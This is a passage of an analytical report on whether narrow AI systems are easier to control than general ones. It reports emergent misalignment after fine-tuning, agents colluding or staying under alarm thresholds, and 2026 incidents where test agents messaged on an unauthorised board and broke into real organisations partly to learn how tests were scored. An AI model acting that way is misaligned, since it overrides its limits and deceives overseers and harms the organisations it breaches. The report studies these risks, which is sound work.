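Fine-tuning is another common way to make a specialised product. A company trains a general model further on contracts, code or medical advice, expecting changes mainly in that field. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an exception after fine-tuning GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on computer code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, when asked questions unrelated to programming, the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

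According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it did not appear when the same team trained models on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material. Bad code alone therefore did not explain the effect. One explanation is that the original examples implied an intention to harm the user, which the model then carried into other conversations. Another is that the training strengthened a hostile character latent in the model. Other researchers look for the cause in the training process itself. Experiments have not yet shown which explanation is right.

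The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the data. Betley and colleagues reported 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that 6.6% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned, which is consistent with the original figure given the sample size. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered it only to between 21% and 24%.

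Domingues and colleagues made the broadest comparison, fine-tuning eight downloadable models on each of 13 sets of examples known to cause the effect. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training. To compare behaviours that were already common with ones that were rare, they divided each increase by the largest increase possible:

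$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If deceptive answers rise from 50% to 70%, the shift is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

| Model | Average shift over all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in general ability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
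| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Larger models were not consistently safer. The two newest, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, but it is too early to conclude that developers have solved the problem. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of it, which may have weakened the effect. Ministral-3-14B also became less capable, so some of its apparent misalignment may have been incompetence. Each combination of model and data had only one training run, and other language models judged the answers.

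The usual test for emergent misalignment can miss much of the effect. Most researchers ask a few general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and report one percentage. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on insecure code. On average, these models scored 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, but they gave more discriminatory answers than before, a shift of 0.18. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect was uneven across questions. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which answers would become worse, a method that might eventually help developers choose better tests.

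### What this means for specialised products

Fine-tuning on sound data is less risky. For 12 of their 13 data sets, Domingues and colleagues trained matching models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no misalignment. But a company doesn't always know how good its data are. A property firm might train a model to advise tenants using thousands of old letters, some of which misled tenants about their deposits. The model could learn to mislead people about evictions and repairs too. Domingues and colleagues also cite experiments in which training on individually harmless examples, such as statements of unusual taste in art, had broad bad effects.

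The adviser's filters would stop it from answering a question about making quick money, so the firm might never see the most obvious sign of trouble. The filters would still let through a dishonest answer on tenancy law. To find the problem, the firm would have to test the model without its filters and on subjects that the letters didn't cover, as though it were selling a general assistant. It would also have to repeat the tests after each round of fine-tuning.

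For some jobs, the firm could use a model that is narrow in its abilities as well as its interface. A small program that sorts tenants' letters into "repairs", "deposits" and "evictions" could learn from bad examples to put eviction notices in the wrong category. Somebody might lose their home because of that mistake, but the program could not invent a false reason for the eviction or persuade the tenant to leave.

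## How narrow systems come to act beyond their scope

The program that sorts tenants' letters can only assign each letter a category, but a landlord could use the categories for a new purpose, such as counting each tenant's repair complaints and refusing to renew the leases of those who complain most. The program would then help decide who loses a home, even though it would still only sort letters.

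Step C3 of the control claim assumes that narrow systems stay narrow in use. People can widen a system's scope by applying it to a new purpose, letting it carry out actions when it previously only gave advice, or joining it to other systems. A system may also exceed its limits through its own actions.

### Old scores for new decisions

Function creep is the spread of a technology from the purpose people accepted it for to purposes nobody discussed. It often happens because reuse is cheap. After one office has paid for a risk score, another can look it up for almost nothing, but checking whether the score suits the second office's decisions takes money and months of work.

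COMPAS, an American score that predicts reoffending, came to be used in sentencing this way. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required written warnings that the company had developed COMPAS to help the corrections department decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing. The court also wanted judges to know that nobody had completed a study checking the scores on people in Wisconsin. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) describes the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. A Wisconsin judge saw his score, rejected a plea deal and gave him two years in prison. At a later hearing, one of the creators of COMPAS testified that he had not designed it for sentencing, and the judge cut the sentence to 18 months.

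A high score can also be right much less often when the score is put to a new use. Suppose a program flags 70% of the people who will reoffend and 30% of those who won't. Among 1,000 prisoners, half of whom will reoffend, it flags 500 people and is right about 350 of them, or 70%. If a city reuses it on 1,000 first-time offenders, of whom 100 will reoffend, it flags 340 people and is right about 70 of them, or 21%. The program is the same in both cases, and the city would discover the drop only by testing it again on first-time offenders.

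Defenders of narrow systems can fairly answer that this is not a loss of control. COMPAS gained no new ability when courts began using it, and a judge could have stopped consulting it at any time. General-purpose models are also easier to reuse, since they need only a new prompt. Function creep therefore weakens the imposition claim more than it weakens claims about control, because people who accepted a score for one decision have no say when it is applied to another. Tang and Green propose that community systems have an expiry date and take on no new tasks without fresh consent. These rules would address the problem if somebody enforced them.

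### Why advice turns into action

Holden Karnofsky hoped that people could keep AI as a tool that gives advice and leaves them to act on it. In the best-known reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete such tools because they are worth more to their owners and learn better.

The economic half of the argument begins with what customers want. They don't want excellent directions, they want to arrive. A person who has to approve each step also slows everything down, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows by how much:

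$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here p is the share of the total time spent on one step, s is how many times faster that step becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. If a step takes half the total time, making it instantaneous only doubles the speed of the whole process.

Suppose a benefits office has software that assesses claims and a clerk who spends five minutes checking each result:

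| Software's time per claim | Total time with the clerk's check | Gain in speed from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 6 minutes | 6 times |
| 6 seconds | 5.1 minutes | 51 times |

The clerk's pace stays the same, but the better the software gets, the more the office would gain by removing her. The office might remove her even if the software alone made somewhat worse decisions than she and the software made together.

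People may also stop adding anything to a system's decisions. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the person mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the openings.

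The other half of the argument is that agents can be more intelligent than tools. An agent can limit itself to answering questions, as a tool does, so with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. It may be much better, because it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a seed company wants to find the temperature at which a seed stops germinating, to within a thousandth of the range. Software that receives results for random temperatures will need something like 1,000 of them, while software that chooses each new temperature can halve the remaining range every time and needs about 10. Similarly, AlphaGo began by learning to predict people's moves in recorded games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself.

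A short essay, *Tools want to become agents*, adds that a tool may recommend its own use as an agent. A mayor might ask planning software for the best way to cut hospital waiting times with the resources she has. Because the software is one of those resources, the best plan may be to let it run the appointments. The essay presents this as a fairly weak argument, and the mayor can refuse, but she would then have to explain to patients why she chose a slower plan.

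These arguments show less about narrowness than they seem to. Choosing which seeds to test gives software no power over anything else, and AlphaGo could act for itself only on a Go board. Gwern also mentions YouTube's move from a system that predicted the next video a person would watch to one that learns from the results of its recommendations. This made the system more of an agent, but its task stayed the same. Competition of this kind pushes systems towards more autonomy, but not necessarily towards a wider range of subjects.

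Drexler, whose report Gwern lists as an opposing view, accepts that useful services will include agents. But he argues that economic and military competition reward the service, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and that no single service needs every skill or an open-ended goal. Developers can therefore limit what each component knows, how much it remembers and how many resources it may use, and can test it separately before reusing it elsewhere. He also distinguishes tactical actions, where speed is often critical, from strategic planning, where the quality of a decision matters more. On this view, the benefits office may well stop having a clerk check each claim, but it has little to gain from letting software decide the purpose of benefits.

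Gwern is probably right that advice-only systems won't last where speed is an advantage. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the leading laboratories are trying to build agents because users want them and it makes business sense. This doesn't refute Drexler. The weak point in his account is that somebody has to restore the limits every time a service is extended, and he concedes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. Gwern concedes that law, fear of rare disasters and worry about failures that hit many machines at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the pressure to adopt them will remain.

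### What narrow systems can do together

A group of services can have a goal that none of its members has. Suppose a hotel owner connects four of them and asks for more bookings:

1. A planner breaks the request into tasks, such as finding out why guests choose the hotel next door.
2. A searcher looks for the answer and reports that the rival has better reviews and lower weekday prices.
3. A coder writes a program that adjusts the hotel's prices every hour and sends offers to former guests.
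4. A payment service buys advertising and rents the computer on which the program runs.

The planner then receives the latest booking figures and sets new tasks. This loop makes the group an agent, because the goal of "more bookings" is never finished. After a month the group may be paying strangers for flattering reviews. Each component could still pass an inspection of its own permissions, because the planner only wrote a plan, the searcher only found somebody who sells reviews, and the payment service only settled an invoice below its limit.

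*Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), takes this possibility much further. It proposes the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. In the paper's example, a group of agents produces a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent organises the work, another searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse them.

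For narrow systems to act together beyond their individual scope on a large scale, they would need to be cheaper than the best general model for most jobs, so that companies keep buying them. They would also need standard ways to find and instruct one another, which protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol have begun to provide. The network of agents will stay sparse while connecting them is expensive. Its abilities could jump if that cost falls to almost nothing or if somebody introduces a much better program for assigning tasks. People might also work inside the network, doing physical or narrow expert jobs for software that sets the objectives.

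A network of narrow systems could act beyond the scope of its members, and people might not notice. A company can test a single model before release, but a network has no release date by which to test it. To detect such networks, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working together and exchange unusually large amounts of information.

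No experiment supports the hypothesis, and its examples leave open how narrow the parts can be. The agent that organises the financial report has to understand a request, divide it up and notice when a result makes no sense. If a general-purpose model does that job, the group does not consist only of narrow systems. If the parts are all narrow, such as a route planner and a payment service, somebody has to design the connection between them, and the result will be a fixed procedure for paying tolls. The comparison with companies has the same gap, because a company's employees are people with general abilities. Markets are a better comparison, since prices can combine the knowledge of traders who each know very little, but markets set prices rather than carry out tasks such as writing a financial report.

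Single models have also grown stronger since the hypothesis appeared. The paper puts most models' limit at software tasks that would take a skilled person less than three hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated a limit of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). A hotel owner may soon have less reason to combine four services, and if she does, all four may run on one general model.

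### Safeguards for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues would let agents deal with one another only inside a controlled market, with four layers of protection:

| Layer | Examples | A weakness the paper acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled links to the outside world, fees for harmful side effects, automatic halts, identities tied to legal owners | Agents are useful only if they affect the outside world, and every link that lets them do so is a possible leak |
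| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, reliable shutdown, a separate enclosure for each agent | Strict containment of a single agent may be impossible |
| Monitoring | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, repeated mock attacks | Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed alarm threshold |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international standards | Whoever captures the central infrastructure could switch off the protections |

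Two measures in the top layer are meant to keep systems narrow. Every agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and the market's software would block any action outside that role. Barriers between groups of agents would also protect the connections between systems, so that an agent that runs code could not directly call one that holds data. At the hotel, the payment service might refuse instructions from the planner unless a person had approved them.

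If four layers of defense each miss one attack in ten, and they fail for unrelated reasons, only one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. But some attacks might defeat every layer at once, perhaps because all four rely on the same model to judge what is suspicious. If 1% of attacks do, at least 100 times as many get through.

Careful safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so buyers may choose agents that skip them. The paper proposes a certificate that buyers would pay extra for. Some owners might also have to deposit a bond before their agents could take on risky work, and would lose it if an independent AI judge found malice or negligence. The paper acknowledges that many of these measures still have to be developed, and that people who approve important actions could receive more requests than they can read.

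### Collusion with and without a conversation

Narrow agents might also start working together without anybody connecting them. Bengio and colleagues argue that if two AIs can reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, cooperation is the rational choice, and nobody has to program it. One agent might be able to find security flaws, another to persuade people and a third to make payments. None could carry out the plan to escape from the bus company alone, but together they would cover most of its steps.

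To conspire, each system must have a goal that the plan serves, recognise that the others could help, and make or understand an offer. A route planner can't do any of this. Drexler adds that diversity makes collusion easier to prevent, because developers can set systems with different designs and tasks to check one another's proposals. A checker that keeps no memory of earlier exchanges can't reward another system for past help. Collusion is harder to prevent among copies of one model, which Bengio and colleagues single out because copies may share the same goals from the start.

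Even very narrow systems can collude without communicating. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and others in which simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They learned to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war and then return gradually to high prices.

Suppose two petrol stations use programs that learn to set prices by trial and error. Each station earns £1,000 a day if both charge a low price and £1,400 if both charge a high one. If only one cuts its price, it earns £1,800 that day. It gains £400 at once but loses £400 for every day of the price war that follows, so the cut doesn't pay if the war lasts more than a day. With enough trials, the programs can learn which prices earn most without a theory of price wars or any message from the other station. The owners may be delighted with the high prices,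 so this is a failure of containment mainly from the point of view of drivers and the law.

### Many small systems or one large one

A hundred narrow systems will usually fail more often than one general system, but do less harm each time. Suppose every system independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year. The chance that at least one of the hundred fails is 63%, against 1% for the single system. If each small failure does a hundredth of the harm, the average harm is the same. But all hundred narrow systems would have to fail in the same year to do as much harm as one failure of the general system, and that will practically never happen. People who mainly fear an irreversible disaster should therefore prefer the narrow systems.

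The advantage disappears if all hundred run on the same model and share its flaws, or if one small system, such as software that designs poisons, can do enormous harm alone.

Systems can also make things worse when each does its job well. Gwern mentions Braess's paradox, in which drivers who each take their own fastest route slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 people drive to work by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. With 2,000 cars on each route, the trip takes 65 minutes. Navigation apps then find a quick lane that links the two narrow roads. Each app correctly directs its driver along both narrow roads as the faster route, but when all 4,000 drivers go that way, the trip takes 80 minutes.

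Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless suspect that many agents may be easier to govern than one, because regulators can watch what passes between agents but can't easily see what happens inside a model. This advantage is real when the agents are simple and exchange few, readable messages, but weaker when thousands of agents exchange messages faster than anyone can read them and responsibility for the result is spread over many owners. The paper suggests treating a group of agents as the law treats a company, which can be liable as a whole even when no employee is clearly to blame.

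### Test agents that reached real systems

In 2026 several agents with limited assignments broke into real organisations. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes an attack between 11 and 13 July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills.

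METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. This fits the older argument that an agent may seek access or resources to pursue an ordinary goal, here one connected with a test.

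The episode is also the best evidence so far on agents that combine without permission. METR could count the messages afterwards, which supports the idea that communication leaves a trail. But OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, so the trail was more useful to investigators than to anyone trying to stop the agents.

Anthropic made a similar disclosure on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), three of its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Here people had set up the boundary incorrectly, and an agent in a faulty test may have trouble telling a real company from a practice target, but the harm to the company is the same whether or not it can.

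All of these were general-purpose models with narrow assignments. The cases show that a narrow assignment does not confine a model that has the skills to go beyond it. They don't show how often an ordinary product, such as the tenancy adviser, would go beyond its assignment, because these agents were being tested on hacking, which is not part of a tenancy adviser's work.

The cases also provide no evidence that systems without general skills escape, although a narrow agent trained only to find and exploit security flaws might have behaved in much the same way as these agents.

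### The nearest cases among narrow systems

There seems to be no documented case of a truly narrow AI system escaping its intended environment by its own actions. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since few people have looked for one, and the 2026 cases were discovered partly because large companies and outside investigators examined their records closely.

Some older events come close to this. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself to thousands of computers, far faster than he had intended. The program was not AI, and it did this with hardly any skill except spreading. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that an automated search for a circuit that would produce a steady rhythm had found one that worked as a radio instead, picking up a signal from a nearby computer. The search had used something outside the experiment that its designers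 had not considered, although the search itself had no way to leave the experiment.

Gwern mentions the most expensive example in passing. On 1 August 2012, a faulty update to trading software at Knight Capital, an American broker, reactivated an old function. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the software sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The software could only trade shares, but it had permission to send orders, and Knight's staff could not find the fault fast enough to stop it.

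## Whether narrow systems can compete with general ones

Step C4 of the control claim assumes that narrow systems are useful enough for people to rely on them instead of general ones. Step V3 of the imposition claim assumes that many groups can afford to build or replace a narrow system. Both assumptions depend on how well narrow systems perform and what they cost, which varies greatly between kinds of job.

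### Jobs that specialised systems do best

Specialised systems are hardest to beat where the input and output are not ordinary language. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence, which chatbots are not built to do. In 2025 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion released Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly a drug molecule will bind to a protein. They reported that it was nearly as accurate as detailed physical simulations and took about a thousandth of the time. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began issuing forecasts from an AI model alongside its physics-based ones, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures.

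These specialised programs mostly compete with physical simulations. A general agent that needs a protein structure or a forecast can run one and read the result, so a drug company has a reason to use both. That isn't enough for C4, because if a general agent chooses which proteins to study and orders the chemicals, AlphaFold's accuracy doesn't make that agent any easier to control.

Competition is more direct in speech recognition, since some general models accept sound as well as text. Launching MAI-Transcribe-1.5 in *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Microsoft AI called it the best transcription model in the world. In Microsoft's own test on 43 languages, the model had the lowest average error rate but came first in only 18 of them. Two of the three rivals Microsoft names are also transcription products. The third, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is one of Google's smaller general models, so the test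 doesn't show how a specialist compares with the largest general models.

Small models can also match large ones on a job that changes little. Microsoft further trained a small coding model for Excel. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that the resulting model equals OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks and costs less to run. The specialist can handle most of the work while a bigger model takes the rarer and harder requests, but the product then still needs a general model.

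### Jobs that general models have taken over

Finance provides an early example of a general model overtaking a specialized one. In 2023 the data company Bloomberg built BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, trained on text that was about half financial. Within months, Xianzhi Li and others compared it with GPT-4 on questions that require arithmetic with figures from company reports. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. But a much simpler program trained only to pick out names in financial documents beat both at that task.

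Mathematics followed a similar course. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later a version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of six in plain English and within the contest's time limit. Google had given this version extra training in mathematics, so it was partly specialised. The result fits the idea that broad training can teach the simpler skills that a hard one depends on.

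By 2026, the leading models scored nearly the same on school mathematics contests. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* reports that on AIME 2025, an American contest, Microsoft's general reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.8%. It adds that nobody had yet published an independent evaluation of Microsoft's model.

In programming, general models usually lead on quality, but specialists can come close for much less money. Microsoft released two models together in June 2026 that are useful to compare because it trained both. In Microsoft's own measurements, the general model, MAI-Thinking-1, scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and the specialised MAI-Code-1-Flash scored 51%. The general model uses 35 billion weights at each step, and the specialist uses 5 billion.

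In November, Microsoft made stronger claims for its new coding model, MAI Code 2. According to Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), it reaches 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. Clubic's *Dans la course à l'IA, Microsoft ne voit aucun inconvénient* points out that the 5% price includes a temporary discount. Without it, the price would be 10% of Anthropic's.

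Whether 96% of the performance is worth the lower price depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a general model costs $1 per programming job and completes 80% of them, while a specialist costs 10 cents per job and completes 96% as many. Over 1,000 jobs, the specialist saves $900 but fails 32 more times, so it is the better buy if each extra failure costs less than about $28. A mistake in a web page's colours might cost less than that, but a mistake in payroll software would probably cost more.

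Specialising also makes a model worse at other tasks, which is what safety advocates want. A model tuned for everyday coding, for example, will be worse at advanced mathematics or scientific research, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing*. But some specialities are themselves dangerous. Microsoft claimed in November that its MAI Cyber 2 Flash, which finds and repairs security flaws, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than 2% of the cost per task. A cheap model that specialises in finding security flaws could be more worrying than an expensive general model that is mediocre at it. Microsoft will offer MAI Cyber 2 Flash only inside its own products, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft annuncia sette modelli AI* (2026).

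For professional work in ordinary language, the strongest specialists are often broad models with extra training. Microsoft says the models it tuned for tasks at McKinsey, the consulting firm, beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost. This result favours specialised products, but it gives little support to the control claim because the tuned models keep their other abilities.

### Total cost and the buyer's choice

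An example with invented round numbers shows how general models can win even where narrow ones would do the job. Suppose a general model costs $500 million to build and $0.1 million to adapt to each task, while a narrow model costs $5 million per task. For n tasks, the total costs in millions of dollars are

$$C_{\text{general}} = 500 + 0.1n, \qquad C_{\text{narrow}} = 5n$$

They are equal when n = 500/4.9, or about 102.

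| Number of tasks | General route | Narrow route |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $502 million | $100 million |
| 102 | $510.2 million | $510 million |
| 200 | $520 million | $1,000 million |
| 1,000 | $600 million | $5,000 million |

If only total cost matters, a society should therefore build narrow models for 20 tasks and a general model for 1,000. But no single buyer pays that total. A housing charity that wants a tenancy adviser compares the $5 million for a narrow model with the $0.1 million for adapting a general model plus the owner's fees for using it. If the general model already exists, the charity will choose it as long as those fees stay below $4.9 million over the life of the product.

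The charity's calculation is the same even if there are only 20 tasks. The owner would then lose money, because 20 customers paying at most $4.9 million each would bring in at most $98 million. But investors who expected thousands of customers might have paid for the model anyway. Once they have spent the $500 million, any fee above the running cost is better for them than none, so narrow models lose customers even though they would have been cheaper for society as a whole.

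With 1,000 tasks, a fee of $0.5 million per task would cover the cost of building the general model. The charity would pay $0.6 million altogether and save $4.4 million. The owner could later raise the fee a lot before a narrow model became cheaper, especially if the specialists who might have built one had found other work.

Narrow models make more financial sense when they are used heavily. If an answer costs 2 cents from the general model and a tenth of a cent from the narrow one, the narrow model makes up its extra $4.9 million cost after about 258 million answers. A telephone company that transcribes every customer call might reach that number, but the charity never will. So the customers with the best financial reason to own a narrow model are often large organisations rather than the small communities that pluralists want to help.

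The result also depends heavily on the price of a narrow model. If each narrow model cost $0.5 million instead of $5 million, the general route would become cheaper only above 1,250 tasks. Copying or pruning a larger model could bring the price down this far, but only if someone had already built the larger model.

The charity's comparison leaves out the harm that a general model might do to other people. If a general model slightly raises the risk that everyone loses control of AI, the charity bears only a tiny part of that added risk but gets the whole saving. So even if everyone preferred a world of narrow systems, they could each still choose to buy general ones.

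### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Microsoft is the largest company to have argued publicly for specialised AI on grounds of safety. It had been developing smaller models partly because of its contract with OpenAI. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the contract barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence and capped the size of the models it could train. After the companies renegotiated, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a superintelligence team on 6 November 2025.

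Suleyman (2025) argued in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that nobody knows how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. Containing it once would not be enough, because it would keep changing. Every laboratory, start-up and government would have to succeed all the time, and he said he had met no developer or safety researcher with a reassuring answer.

His alternative is "humanist superintelligence", AI that is far better than people at solving particular problems but has limited autonomy and remains under human control. He expected a series of domain-specific superintelligences to provide almost all the benefits of one unlimited system, with "less severe alignment or containment challenges". This is the most ambitious form of the control claim, because it applies to systems far more capable than any expert.

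Suleyman gave three examples: medicine, clean energy and an AI companion for everyone. The companion would teach, plan, get things done and provide emotional support, so it would need to be about as general as any product now on sale. Medicine and clean energy are each limited to one field, but those fields are broad. Under energy, he includes designing materials, managing supply chains and helping to achieve nuclear fusion. A system that did all three would need many of the abilities that people fear in a general system.

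He also conceded that less safe approaches might develop faster and operate more freely, and called this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together. When Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) raised the risk that Microsoft's approach would be costlier or less efficient than its rivals', he answered, "It's a difficult one to manage." In the same interview he said performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps improve AI, and that Microsoft was pursuing it. That is hard to reconcile with his essay, where he gives continuous self-improvement as the reason containment is so difficult.

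### The medical example

Suleyman's main evidence was the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). He wrote that it correctly diagnosed 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors "max out at about 20%" and order many more expensive tests. The study behind these figures supports a more limited claim.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 of the journal's cases into interactive puzzles. The diagnostician starts with two or three sentences about a patient and may ask questions, order tests or give a final answer. One language model has the full case file and reveals only what the diagnostician asks for. Another judges whether the final answer is close enough to the true diagnosis that treatment would be much the same. The researchers also estimated the cost of each visit and test.

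MAI-DxO uses a single language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending, and one checks for errors. The main results used o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 practising doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
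| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors averaged 20% accuracy, and the best of them got 41%. The version of MAI-DxO that reached 85.5% accuracy spent more than twice as much per case as the doctors. A different version spent about a fifth less than the doctors and was right in 80% of cases, which is still four times their average.

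The study's conditions put the doctors at a disadvantage. All were generalists, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist, and they could not consult colleagues, search engines or other online sources. The researchers banned searching because the published cases, with their answers, are online. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious illness in someone who didn't have one. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits and do not claim to have shown that MAI-DxO works in a clinic.

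The panel improved on the model alone. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Used alone, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

But most of the accuracy came from o3, which was right in 78.6% of cases with only a short set of instructions. Nori and colleagues tried the same panel with models from several other companies, including Google, Anthropic and Meta, and it raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average. They attribute the results to the breadth of these models, which combine a general practitioner's range with a specialist's depth. Suleyman therefore used the success of a general model as evidence for domain-specific AI, since MAI-DxO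 is narrow only in the sense that the tenancy adviser is.

Computer diagnosis is another example. Decades ago, researchers built narrow, expert-level programs for kidney disease, pathology and injuries. Nori and colleagues say the programs never spread widely because experts had to supply the probabilities connecting each disease with its symptoms. General models made that work largely unnecessary.

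### What Microsoft released in 2026

By 2026 Microsoft was building both specialised and general models. In June, Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, announced seven models. Some were specialised for code, images, speech or transcription, but Microsoft offers the flagship, MAI-Thinking-1, for a wide range of business tasks (Microsoft AI, 2026, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*). Suleyman repeated that such systems must remain tools under human control. According to *Microsoft AI CEO* (Jungco, 2026), he also described the models' capabilities in an interview that month as building blocks for more advanced systems. If Microsoft combines them, the resulting system will not have the safety advantage he claimed for keeping domains separate.

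In October Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. The claim rests on private tests. A base model is the general model from which a company builds its other language models, so he was claiming a lead in general AI. The November models were mostly specialised, but Microsoft said it was also working on a leading general-purpose language model.

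The company's reason for specialising also changed. In 2025 Suleyman presented specialising as safer, though it might be slower. By November 2026, in an interview quoted by The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity* (2026), he was saying that building for separate domains let the company match rivals at low cost. He added that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had focused his attention on safeguards, and that preventing harmful actions was his top priority. Low cost may do more than any safety argument to spread specialised models, since customers who don't care about superintelligence will still buy them. But a company that specialises to save money will stop when a general model becomes cheaper.

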